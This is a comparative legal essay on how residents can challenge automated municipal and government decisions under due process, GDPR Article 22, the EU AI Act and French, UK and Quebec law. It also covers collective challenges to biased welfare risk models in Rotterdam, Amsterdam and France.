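In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an authority must offer a hearing before it stops a recipient's welfare payments. New York City could stop payments after a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that a recipient no longer qualified. The recipient got seven days' notice and could object in writing, but could appear at a hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that this was too late for people who depended on the money for food and rent. The authority must first give the recipient notice with reasons and a chance to speak to an impartial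 decision-maker and question opposing witnesses. The decision must rest on the law and the evidence at the hearing.

The court was less generous six years later. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge lost his federal disability benefits without a prior hearing. The court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it.
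3. The public interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits were not based on financial need, the evidence was mainly written medical reports, and he could recover back payments if he won a later hearing.

The test fits automated decisions fairly well because courts applying it consider how often errors occur, not who or what makes them. If Mrs Dorn, the invented tenant whose city ended her housing support because a register still listed her son at her address, lived in an American city, her private interest would be strong, since she might lose her home. The risk of error would be considerable because registers are often out of date. Showing her the salary that the software counted and giving her two weeks to reply would probably have revealed the mistake. The burden on the city would be some postage, staff time and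 two weeks of support that it might not get back.

A hypothetical example shows why the second factor concerns the value of *additional* procedure. Suppose the software ends support for 1,000 households a year, 100 of them wrongly. Sending each household a letter with time to reply costs $20 per household and reveals 70 of the errors, so the city spends under $300 for each error found. Holding a hearing for every household costs $400 per household and reveals 85. Replacing the letters with hearings would cost $380,000 more and help 15 more households, at about $25,000 each. A judge would probably require the letters, and a hearing for anyone who asked for one, but not a hearing for all 1,000 households.

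Judges don't do this calculation, and *Mathews* provides no formula for weighing a family's rent against a city's budget. They also need to know how often the software is wrong, which the city can measure much more easily than Mrs Dorn can.

Under the same factors, a short hearing after the city issues a parking ticket is normally enough. The motorist risks a modest sum that the city can refund, and full hearings for every ticket would be very expensive.

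The US Supreme Court has never settled whether due process protects first-time applicants for a benefit as it protects recipients, although several lower courts have protected applicants. German courts draw a similar line between recipients and applicants. Due process also does not require individual hearings on general measures. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that property owners were entitled to a hearing on their individual shares of a street-paving bill. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it held that owners had no right to a hearing when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. By the same reasoning, an owner today could contest the floor area that a valuation model used for her house, but probably could not demand a hearing on a setting that raised every value in the city. She would have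 to complain to her elected representatives, like the Austrian or Estonian resident who lost her bus stop.

#### A budget letter in Idaho and traffic cameras in Chicago

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities successfully challenged, on due process grounds, the statistical tool Idaho's health department used to set their annual care budgets. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the department's letters gave the new amount without properly explaining the cut. Without that explanation, recipients could not tell whether to dispute an answer in their assessment, a calculation or the formula itself. A federal judge blocked the cuts until the department gave better notice, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. In 2016 the judge also held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The case concerned a state agency, but the same constitutional rule binds cities.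 Lawyers litigated for years on behalf of a large group, which few people with one reduced budget could have managed alone.

Chicago fined vehicle owners $90 when a camera caught their cars running a red light, even if someone else had been driving. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the scheme. The judges considered it reasonable to fine the owner, since a camera identifies the car more easily than the driver, and owners could get a hearing.

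A later group of motorists relied instead on Chicago's own ordinance, which required the city to send a second notice before finding an owner liable. They alleged that the city had skipped this notice and added late penalties too early. A state judge let the case go ahead in 2016, and the city agreed to settle for $38.75 million in 2017. This procedural argument was much more successful than the argument that it was unfair to fine owners who were not driving. Lawyers for an individual motorist might sensibly check whether the city followed its own procedure before they challenge the use of the camera.

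### Australia and the computer-generated letter

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can remake many federal decisions, and courts can review whether they were lawful. Both kinds of review usually require a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an issue was whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision.

In 2014 a tax official used a template system to produce a letter to a Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the office later told him that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest and that he still owed it.

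The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that someone has reached through a mental process and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached, so it was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up as authorities increasingly make decisions without human thought. He also thought it would undermine certainty if an authority could disown a letter on which a person was entitled to rely. The High Court refused to hear an appeal.

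Pintarich wanted the letter to count as a decision because it favoured him. The reasoning against him could also harm someone who wants to appeal a computer-generated refusal, since the authority could argue that it made no decision. An Amsterdam authority argued this about its digital form and lost.

The danger in Australia is real but limited. Some federal statutes, including the one on social security administration, treat a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. Courts can also order an authority to make a decision it has a duty to make. And *Pintarich* involved an official who carelessly used a template, so later judges could distinguish it from a case about a system designed to decide by itself. Still, Kerr had the better argument from the recipient's point of view, because the recipient sees only the letter and cannot know what the official was thinking.

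Australia's federal government has not yet replaced this patchwork with a general statute. A royal commission recommended reform in July 2023 after investigating Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. Three years later, the government gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). The government was unlikely to support it and was still consulting on its own version, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

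For now, much of the control comes earlier, when parliament considers a law that would permit automation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will ask whether a computer would make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual judgement. Germany's Section 35a forbids full automation of such decisions, whereas an Australian committee can only object. Ordinary council decisions in Sydney or Melbourne come under state law, so neither this scrutiny nor the planned federal framework covers them.

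### Canada's federal directive and its cities

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has set detailed rules for federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about the public. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, explain decisions, and tell people what recourse they have. Explanations must be more detailed where the impact is greater, and a human must make the final decision in the two highest of four impact categories.

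The directive requires a department to tell applicants about any appeal the law already provides, but it does not create new ones. Without a right of appeal, an applicant has only the general remedies, such as judicial review. A department that breaks the rules answers mainly to the Treasury Board.

The directive does not apply to cities, which operate under provincial law. Quebec law gives people specific rights over automated decisions, but residents of other provinces depend mostly on ordinary appeals and the courts. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Baker* (1999) that the more a decision matters to someone's life, the more procedural protection they should have. In *Vavilov* (2019), it added that when an authority has to give reasons, those reasons must justify the result to the person affected.

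For smaller disputes, some cities have procedures much like the English one. A Toronto motorist can ask a screening officer to review a parking penalty, and then take the case to a hearing officer on the city's Administrative Penalty Tribunal. The hearing officer's decision is final, so a motorist who still disagrees can only seek judicial review, which will almost certainly cost more than the penalty.

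## The view that automated decisions need rights of their own

Quebec and the European Union both give people rights that apply only when software makes a decision or plays a large part in it. Supporters of such rights accept that an ordinary appeal can correct a wrong fine. But they argue that general law assumes an official looked at the case, and that its safeguards protect people much less when nobody did.

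Supporters of this view argue that the duty to give reasons is harder to enforce when a program makes the decision. An official who refuses a benefit had some reason, good or bad, and a judge can ask her about it. When the refusal comes from a program, the staff who deal with the objection may know little more than the applicant. They can see the outcome, but the company that wrote the program may treat how it was reached as a trade secret.

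Opacity can also hide the mistake itself. Mrs Dorn, the invented tenant with the out-of-date register entry, could see what was wrong once she had her file. A father whose daughter misses a school place can't check the result that way, because her rank depends on where all the other applicants live. Supporters also argue that a careless clerk affects only the files they handle, while a wrong setting affects every file until somebody notices, which is hard when each resident sees only their own letter.

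The idea dates from 1978, when France's data protection act prohibited administrative decisions that assessed human behaviour solely from an automated profile. The act also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995 and carried it into the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

Scale is the weakest argument here for individual rights. If a wrong setting affects 3,000 households and one of them gets a human review, the other 2,999 are no better off. Opacity and the lack of an official to talk to are stronger grounds, because an explanation, or a conversation with someone who can change the decision, helps the person who asks for it.

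### Article 22 of the GDPR, element by element

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if the case has all of these elements:

- There is a decision about the resident as an individual. The EU's Court of Justice reads the word "decision" broadly, but a new bus network isn't a decision about any one passenger.
- The decision rests on automated processing of personal data. A number plate is personal data, since the city can trace the owner from it.
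- The processing is the sole basis of the decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an official's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data.
- The decision has legal effects for the resident or affects her in a similarly significant way. A fine creates a duty to pay. The guidelines give the refusal of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, and treat decisions on access to education as significant.

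Calling Article 22 a "right" is slightly misleading. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that it is a prohibition, so an authority has to comply with it even if the resident doesn't know about it.

The prohibition has exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract with the person and for decisions the person has explicitly consented to. A city can rarely use either, because a parking fine isn't a contract and consent is hardly freely given when refusing means going without a benefit. Public bodies therefore rely mostly on a third exception, which allows solely automated decisions if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable measures to protect the people affected.

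Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention, an opportunity to express a view and an opportunity to contest the decision, but only under the contract and consent exceptions. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. But the Court of Justice later relied on the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to hold that such a law must provide at least those rights and must also require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors.

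Dutch law shows how little Article 22 of the GDPR can add for a city's residents. Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a legal duty or a public task. A private company that relies on Article 40 can meet the safeguards requirement by offering human intervention and a way to contest the decision. The act lists no such safeguards for public bodies, because the government considered that objection and appeal already protected residents. A motorist who invokes Article 22 against a scan-car fine therefore gets only the right to object that he already had. Finland's rule on human review requires more of Finnish authorities.

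The Dutch exception doesn't cover profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics such as reliability or behaviour. A city would need a specific statute to stop someone's benefits based solely on a machine-learned risk score.

Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data and ethnic origin. A city may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A recital also says that solely automated decisions should not be made about children. Recitals are not binding, but if this one were, it would rule out much school placement software. The 2018 guidelines treat it as strong advice, not an absolute ban.

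### Scores and explanations before the EU court

The *SCHUFA* case (2023) began when a lender turned down a German woman who had a poor credit score. She asked SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, what data it held on her and how it had weighed them. The agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whether to lend.

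The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks nearly always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges wanted to close a gap that could have left the woman without an explanation from either the agency or the bank. The agency knew how it had reached the score but claimed it hadn't made a decision, while the bank had made the decision but usually couldn't explain the score.

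Cities can have similar arrangements. If a regional agency scored benefit applicants and municipalities nearly always followed the score, the agency would probably be making automated decisions. This is less clear when the same authority calculates the score and makes the decision, because it can answer for both and the gap doesn't arise.

The second judgment concerns the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right applies whichever exception the authority relies on, so a law that authorises automated fines doesn't by itself remove it.

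In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court ruled that the credit firm owed her information about the assessment, but the firm supplied very little. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the firm had done enough.

The Court of Justice held that the firm had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is an adequate explanation. The Court suggested that telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough.

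For Mrs Dorn, that would mean a short letter explaining that the city added her son's salary to her income because the register listed him at her address, and that her support would have continued without his salary. For the father, an adequate explanation would give his daughter's distance from the school, the distance of the last child admitted and how the software measured both. If it measured in a straight line across a river, as Gothenburg's did, he could learn that from the letter.

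The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. National law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. The ruling applies more widely than the Italian judgments on suppliers' confidentiality, because it covers every member state and private companies too.

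Access requests can take too long to help someone challenge a decision. An authority has one month to answer a request and can take two more if it is complex. Deadlines for objections and appeals are often shorter, so anyone who waits for the explanation before deciding whether to object may lose the right to do so. It is safer to object first and send the details later.

The GDPR also does not determine what happens to an administrative decision made in breach of Article 22. National law largely determines whether the breach makes a fine invalid or only gives the motorist grounds for a complaint or a damages claim.

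### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's rights don't require full automation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, sets out the four provisions that matter most to residents:

- Article 26(11) requires a deployer, such as a city, to inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
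- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, human oversight and the arrangements for complaints.
- Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it.
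- Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

These provisions are useful but fairly limited. A city sends the results of its Article 27 assessment to the regulator, not to the residents concerned. The regulator has to take an Article 85 complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act doesn't require it to resolve the complainant's own case. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but not to a human review or a new decision. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it will mainly be useful for decisions that an official formally takes.

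The range of decisions covered is narrow too. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes school admission and public benefits but not ordinary parking enforcement or property valuation. Even a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if the system only performs a minor or preparatory task and does not profile people. The company that supplies the system makes this assessment itself, but must document and register it.

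The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system that infers how to produce its output. A recital excludes programs that only execute rules people wrote, but the boundary is unclear because the Act's classification codes now include expert and knowledge-based systems, which can draw conclusions from rules that people have encoded. A benefits program that draws conclusions from a large body of legislation might count as AI, but a program that sorts children by distance almost certainly doesn't.

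### When the AI Act's rights take effect

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Articles 26 and 27 are in Section 3, so they don't bind cities yet. Articles 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay affects only Chapter III. Residents have therefore formally had a right to an explanation since August 2026.

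In practice, residents almost certainly can't use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A resident's lawyer could argue that Annex III identifies the systems clearly enough without that rule.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is harder to overcome. If a high-risk system was put into service before the postponed date of 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Any such system that produces a decision before that date is already in service, so the exemption covers it. Article 111(2) expressly keeps the Act's prohibitions in force for these systems but makes no similar exception for Article 86.

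The best opposing argument is based on the amendment's recitals, which describe the grace period as time for suppliers to meet design and certification requirements. Sending a resident a letter of explanation is not one of those requirements. A court could find this argument persuasive, but a resident would be unwise to rely on it while an appeal deadline is running.

Suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if nobody has changed the design. A resident whose city uses AI to assess benefit claims today might wait until then for an explanation under Article 86, unless a major redesign after December 2027 brings the date forward.

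The grace period will also cover some systems that a city buys later. According to the recitals, it applies to every unit of a type and model that was lawfully on the market or in service by the cutoff date, provided the design stays the same. If one city installed a program in 2026 and its neighbour bought the same program in 2028, the neighbour could also have until August 2030. It is unclear how Article 27 would then apply to the older installation, because the duty to assess applies to the first use, which would have been four years earlier.

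Residents can already complain to the regulator under Article 85 about some suspected breaches of the Act. For example, the Act's ban on certain forms of social scoring has applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed the AI Act delays in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The package would also have replaced the right in GDPR Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. Under the new version, a company could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

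*Assessment of the first draft*, by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warned that this could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. The change would have mattered less to cities, because the Commission kept the exception for decisions that a law authorises.

Member state governments negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU, which is separate from the Council of Europe. EDRi reported that their first compromise draft, in early 2026, dropped the rewrite and left Article 22 unchanged. By June the governments had worked through five drafts, and the text amended fourteen other articles of the GDPR, according to the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

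The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes changes on AI training, sensitive data and cookies but none to Article 22, which suggests that the position still leaves out the rewrite. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. In October, the privacy group noyb's *Ranking* examined more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. For now, Article 22 remains in force as the EU adopted it in 2016.

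Both the Commission's proposal and the Council's first draft would also let organisations refuse abusive access requests, a change that could affect residents more. At present, people don't have to justify a request. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient could have a free copy of his records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

The Council's draft would offer some protection by requiring the organisation to show that a request was made with abusive intent. EDRi wants the law to specify that a request isn't abusive because it is broad or made to check whether the processing was lawful. Without that, a city might refuse a resident who wants her data to prepare an appeal. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports similar concerns from a trade union study about workers, and gives the example of Uber drivers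 who used access requests to defend their rights.

### France, the United Kingdom and Quebec

French law has the widest coverage. Under a 2016 statute, an authority that takes an individual decision on the basis of an algorithm must state this in the decision. If the person asks, it must explain in intelligible terms:

- how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way
- which data it processed and where they came from
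- the parameters, and where relevant their weights, as applied to that person
- the operations the algorithm carried out

The duty applies to decisions made using simple rules as well as AI, even if an official took part. It has exceptions, such as when disclosure would make offences harder to detect, so a city may resist explaining a fraud score.

France is stricter about solely automated decisions. Since July 2020 such a decision has been void if it doesn't mention the algorithm, so that omission can be enough for a resident to get it overturned. The GDPR doesn't clearly provide this. An authority also can't use software alone to decide an administrative appeal. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, ruled in 2018 that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

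The United Kingdom has relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Unless sensitive data are involved, organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means, provided they give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

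The change has some benefit for council decisions, because the safeguards now apply whatever the legal basis of the decision. But the 2025 Act also abolished a procedure for decisions that a law authorised, which required the authority to notify the person in writing and gave them a month to demand a fresh decision. A minister can also make regulations on which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, and so widen or narrow the safeguards without a new act of Parliament.

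Quebec's rule for public bodies, in force since September 2023, is the simplest. A public body that uses personal information to make a decision entirely by automated processing must tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, main factors and parameters behind the decision, and tell the person of their right to have that information corrected. It must also let the person put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

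Quebec's law doesn't require an automated decision to have a significant effect, so nobody has to argue about whether a small fine is serious enough to qualify. Its weakness is that it covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing.

### When the city calls the system decision support

Critics of special rights object, with good reason, that, as with Germany's section 35a, a city can avoid a right limited to solely automated decisions by having an official click "approve". The resident then loses the special right and is still unlikely to get a real human judgement.

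To decide whether a decision was solely automated, courts look at what staff actually do, not at whether the system is called decision support. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in a case brought by Uber drivers who had lost access to their accounts. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act and treated the decisions as solely automated.

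Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a similar approach to a public body in December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*. The state employment service had developed a program that grouped jobseekers by their estimated chances of finding work, to help advisers decide on support. The court held that the grouping could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did. The ruling matters for cities because the same authority both calculated the result and acted on it.

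The argument depends on facts that the city holds. Suppose an official signs 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day and disagrees with two. That leaves her 72 seconds per file, and a judge might well conclude that the program is making the decisions. If she signs 20 a day and disagrees with very few, she may be checking carefully and finding that the program is usually right. A low rate of disagreement proves little by itself, and the resident may not be able to get even that figure.

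The objection is therefore right about Quebec and only partly right about the GDPR and the British act. It is much weaker against the French duty and Article 86 of the AI Act, which both cover decisions that officials make with the help of software. A resident who falls outside Article 22 can still use the ordinary right of access to obtain the personal data the city holds, which will normally include any score it has given her.

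### Three city decisions tested against each right

The table applies each set of rules to the same three invented decisions, as if each had been made where those rules apply. One is a parking fine that a scan car produces and nobody checks. Another is a school place that software allocates by distance alone, also without a check. The third is a benefit refusal that an AI system recommends and an official signs.

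| Right | Parking fine | School place by distance | Benefit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies, but national law can authorise the fine | Applies, but national law can authorise the placement | Only if the official's role isn't meaningful or she draws strongly on the recommendation |
| GDPR explanation of the logic | Yes | Yes | Clearly only if Article 22 applies |
| AI Act Articles 26(11), 27 and 86 | No, not a listed use | Almost certainly not, because a simple rule isn't AI | Yes, from December 2027 for new systems and by August 2030 for existing ones |
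| AI Act Article 85 complaint | Only about another breach, such as a prohibited practice | Only about another breach | Yes, once the duties above apply |
| French explanation | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless an exception for secrecy applies |
| UK safeguards | Yes | Yes | Only if human involvement isn't meaningful |
| Quebec rule | Yes | Yes | No, because an official takes part |

Most of these laws protect the motorist with the parking fine well, but he needs them least, because a receipt will often win him an ordinary objection. The father gains more from them, because he can't check his daughter's rank without knowing the method and the cut-off distance.

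Benefit applicants have the most to lose, but outside France their rights are the least certain. If a city refuses an applicant in 2027 on an AI system's recommendation, she will have to show that the official exercised hardly any judgement, or rely on the ordinary objection. A legislature that wanted to help her sooner could copy the French rule, which requires an explanation even if an official signed the decision and the software is not AI.

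## The view that systems must be challenged collectively

Even a full explanation under French law tells a benefit applicant only about her own file. The unions, welfare organisations and digital rights groups that favour collective challenge think this is not enough, because a fault in a program may show up only when someone compares many files. They want organisations, ombudsmen and auditors to be able to challenge the system as a whole.

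Part of their argument is statistical. Suppose a city has 10,000 benefit recipients, half of them women, and a program selects 600 women and 400 men for investigation. A woman then has a 12 per cent chance of being investigated and a man 8 per cent, but the letter a selected woman receives shows only that the city picked her. The difference might be justified if women's files contained more errors. To find out, someone would have to compare how often the investigations in each group found nothing wrong, and no individual recipient has those records.

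Supporters also argue that the same error can affect many residents, while a successful challenge helps only the person who brought it. A Dutch judge, for example, can annul one tax bill but leave the unlawful rule behind it in force. This is a fair point, although individual cases can help other people too. The Italian teachers went to court over their own postings, and Italian judges have since applied the resulting principles to other authorities. But setting such a precedent takes a claimant who keeps litigating for years when she could have settled.

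The argument is most convincing for risk scores that select people for investigation, because there may be nothing to appeal. Dutch law allows objections only to decisions with legal consequences, and generally rules out separate objections to the steps that prepare them. Opening an investigation into a benefit recipient doesn't yet change her rights. If the investigators find nothing, there is no decision to appeal. If they find undeclared income and the city cuts her benefit, she can appeal, but the case will be about the income. A judge might disregard evidence from a discriminatory investigation, but she would first have to prove the discrimination, which would take other people's records.

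### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them every year. In 2017 it began using a machine learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to flag people who might be breaking the rules. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the model and found that it used 315 inputs per person, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, marital status and caseworkers' subjective assessments.

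The model learned its weights from about 12,700 past investigations. If investigators had looked harder at some groups in those years, the model could learn to do the same. The journalists found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise a person's score. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the bias fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas, and that the city could have spotted it beforehand by studying the model's input categories.

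Mrs Dorn, the invented tenant, could point to a false entry in a register, but a Rotterdam mother with a high score might have found that every fact about her was correct. Her complaint would have been about how the model weighted those facts, and she had no way of seeing the weighting.

The city's independent audit office raised concerns before journalists did. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021), warned that a variable that stood in for low literacy could lead to biased results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city executive accepted all six of the report's recommendations. Within days, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights coalition, had asked the council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this could be lawful. They wanted the city to help recipients with their paperwork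 instead.

Removing the bias was difficult. More than half of Rotterdam's residents are first- or second-generation migrants, and although the model didn't use ethnicity directly, other variables could reveal it. The city's director of income told reporters that staff had tried to remove some of these variables after the audit but others remained, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funds and republishes journalism.

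Lighthouse Reports says regular use of the model ended in mid-2021, when Rotterdam put it on hold to update it. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city discontinued it in 2023, after the journalists had published. Both accounts can be true if the city paused the model in 2021 and abandoned it in 2023. In that case, the model had stopped selecting people well before the press exposed it, and the audit probably deserves more of the credit.

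None of this gave individual recipients much basis for a challenge. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes Imane, a mother of three whom two investigators questioned in October 2021, a few weeks after she had abdominal surgery. She had to prove her innocence or risk losing the money for her rent and food. The model was on hold by then, so it is unclear whether a score played any part in her investigation, and someone in her position could hardly have found out.

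### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build Smart Check as a fair model for new welfare applications. It used 15 data points, excluding gender and nationality. According to the Algorithm Register, an employee of the city's enforcement department investigated the applications it flagged. An applicant who passed that check and got her benefit would again have had no refusal to appeal.

Early tests showed bias, so the developers revised the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot phase, believed the model could make the benefits system more efficient and less biased. The city's register entry listed equal treatment among the advantages and cited a bias analysis that covered age, country of birth and nationality. The city tried the model on real applications in 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to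 the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), and the city scrapped the model.

The bias against women is good evidence for the collective view. Leaving gender out of the inputs did not prevent it, presumably because other data differed between women and men. No woman could have found it by reading her own file, because the file contained no factual errors and no mention of her sex as a reason.

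Critics objected well before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was astonished to learn in February 2023 that it wanted to run every welfare application through an algorithm (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). An advisory council that included benefit recipients also opposed the plan. After the pilot, the GroenLinks and D66 parties asked for a technical session on the model and its evaluation, and on 17 April 2024 the city council backed the alderman's decision to stop, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

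It's hard to say how much the critics achieved. They kept up the political pressure, but the project ended because of figures from the city's own pilot. If the city had skipped the pilot or kept the results private, it might still be using the model.

### Associations in court

The best-known collective victory in this field is the Dutch judgment on SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI was a national system that combined data, such as tax and benefit records, from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Municipalities could request it for particular neighbourhoods, and in July 2019 Rotterdam's council debated its use in the districts of Bloemhof and Hillesluis.

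Human rights and privacy organisations sued the Dutch state in the civil courts in 2018, and FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the residents could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the state did not appeal.

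The court also held that a risk report has a significant effect on a person's private life, even though it changes nobody's legal position. That was enough under Article 8, and the court left open whether the report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR. The organisations didn't have to produce a resident who had lost money because of SyRI. Such a resident could have been hard to find, because the law did not require the authorities to tell people that a report about them existed.

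Even so, the judgment applied to only one system. Rotterdam's own model did not depend on the SyRI legislation, and the city kept using the model for more than a year after the ruling.

In France, a larger case concerns the national family benefits fund, CNAF. Every month its algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights association leading the case. Unemployment, a low income and disability benefits all raise a person's score. CNAF (2026) calls the algorithm a decision aid that helps inspectors concentrate on high-risk files, and says the fund also selects files because of inconsistencies or third-party reports.

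In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the scoring system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They needed a decision to challenge, so they had first asked the fund to withdraw the system. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) contests the fund's implied refusal. By first requesting withdrawal, an association can turn a complaint about a whole system into an ordinary administrative case.

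The plaintiffs have collected useful evidence. France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, sent the court an opinion in October 2025 that supported the claim of discrimination. In December the plaintiffs submitted an internal CNAF study from 2025 that they say acknowledged discriminatory effects. The fund's ethics committee had also discussed the risk of litigation. The committee expected that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, and warned that a decisive score might count as an automated decision even if a human took part (CNAF, 2025).

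CNAF published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January 2026, but it had only started using that version that month, and the contested refusal dates from when the 2018 model was in use. The association asked for the older model on 28 January and was still waiting when it filed its next brief (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). By then, 25 organisations had joined the case. They want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice so that a ruling would apply across the Union. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and they expected a public hearing that spring.

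French associations have already won changes to another national system. On 5 May 2026 the Conseil d'État ordered the state to guarantee normal access to ANEF, the online service foreigners use to deal with the administration (summarised in the Conseil d'État's *Public services*). Among other measures, it gave the state six months to let users report and correct errors. A foreigner who sued over her own stalled application could at best have hoped for progress on that application.

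### Representation under Article 80 of the GDPR

Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a resident can also authorise an organisation to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for her. The organisation must be a non-profit body with public-interest aims that is active in data protection. It can claim compensation on her behalf only if national law allows this.

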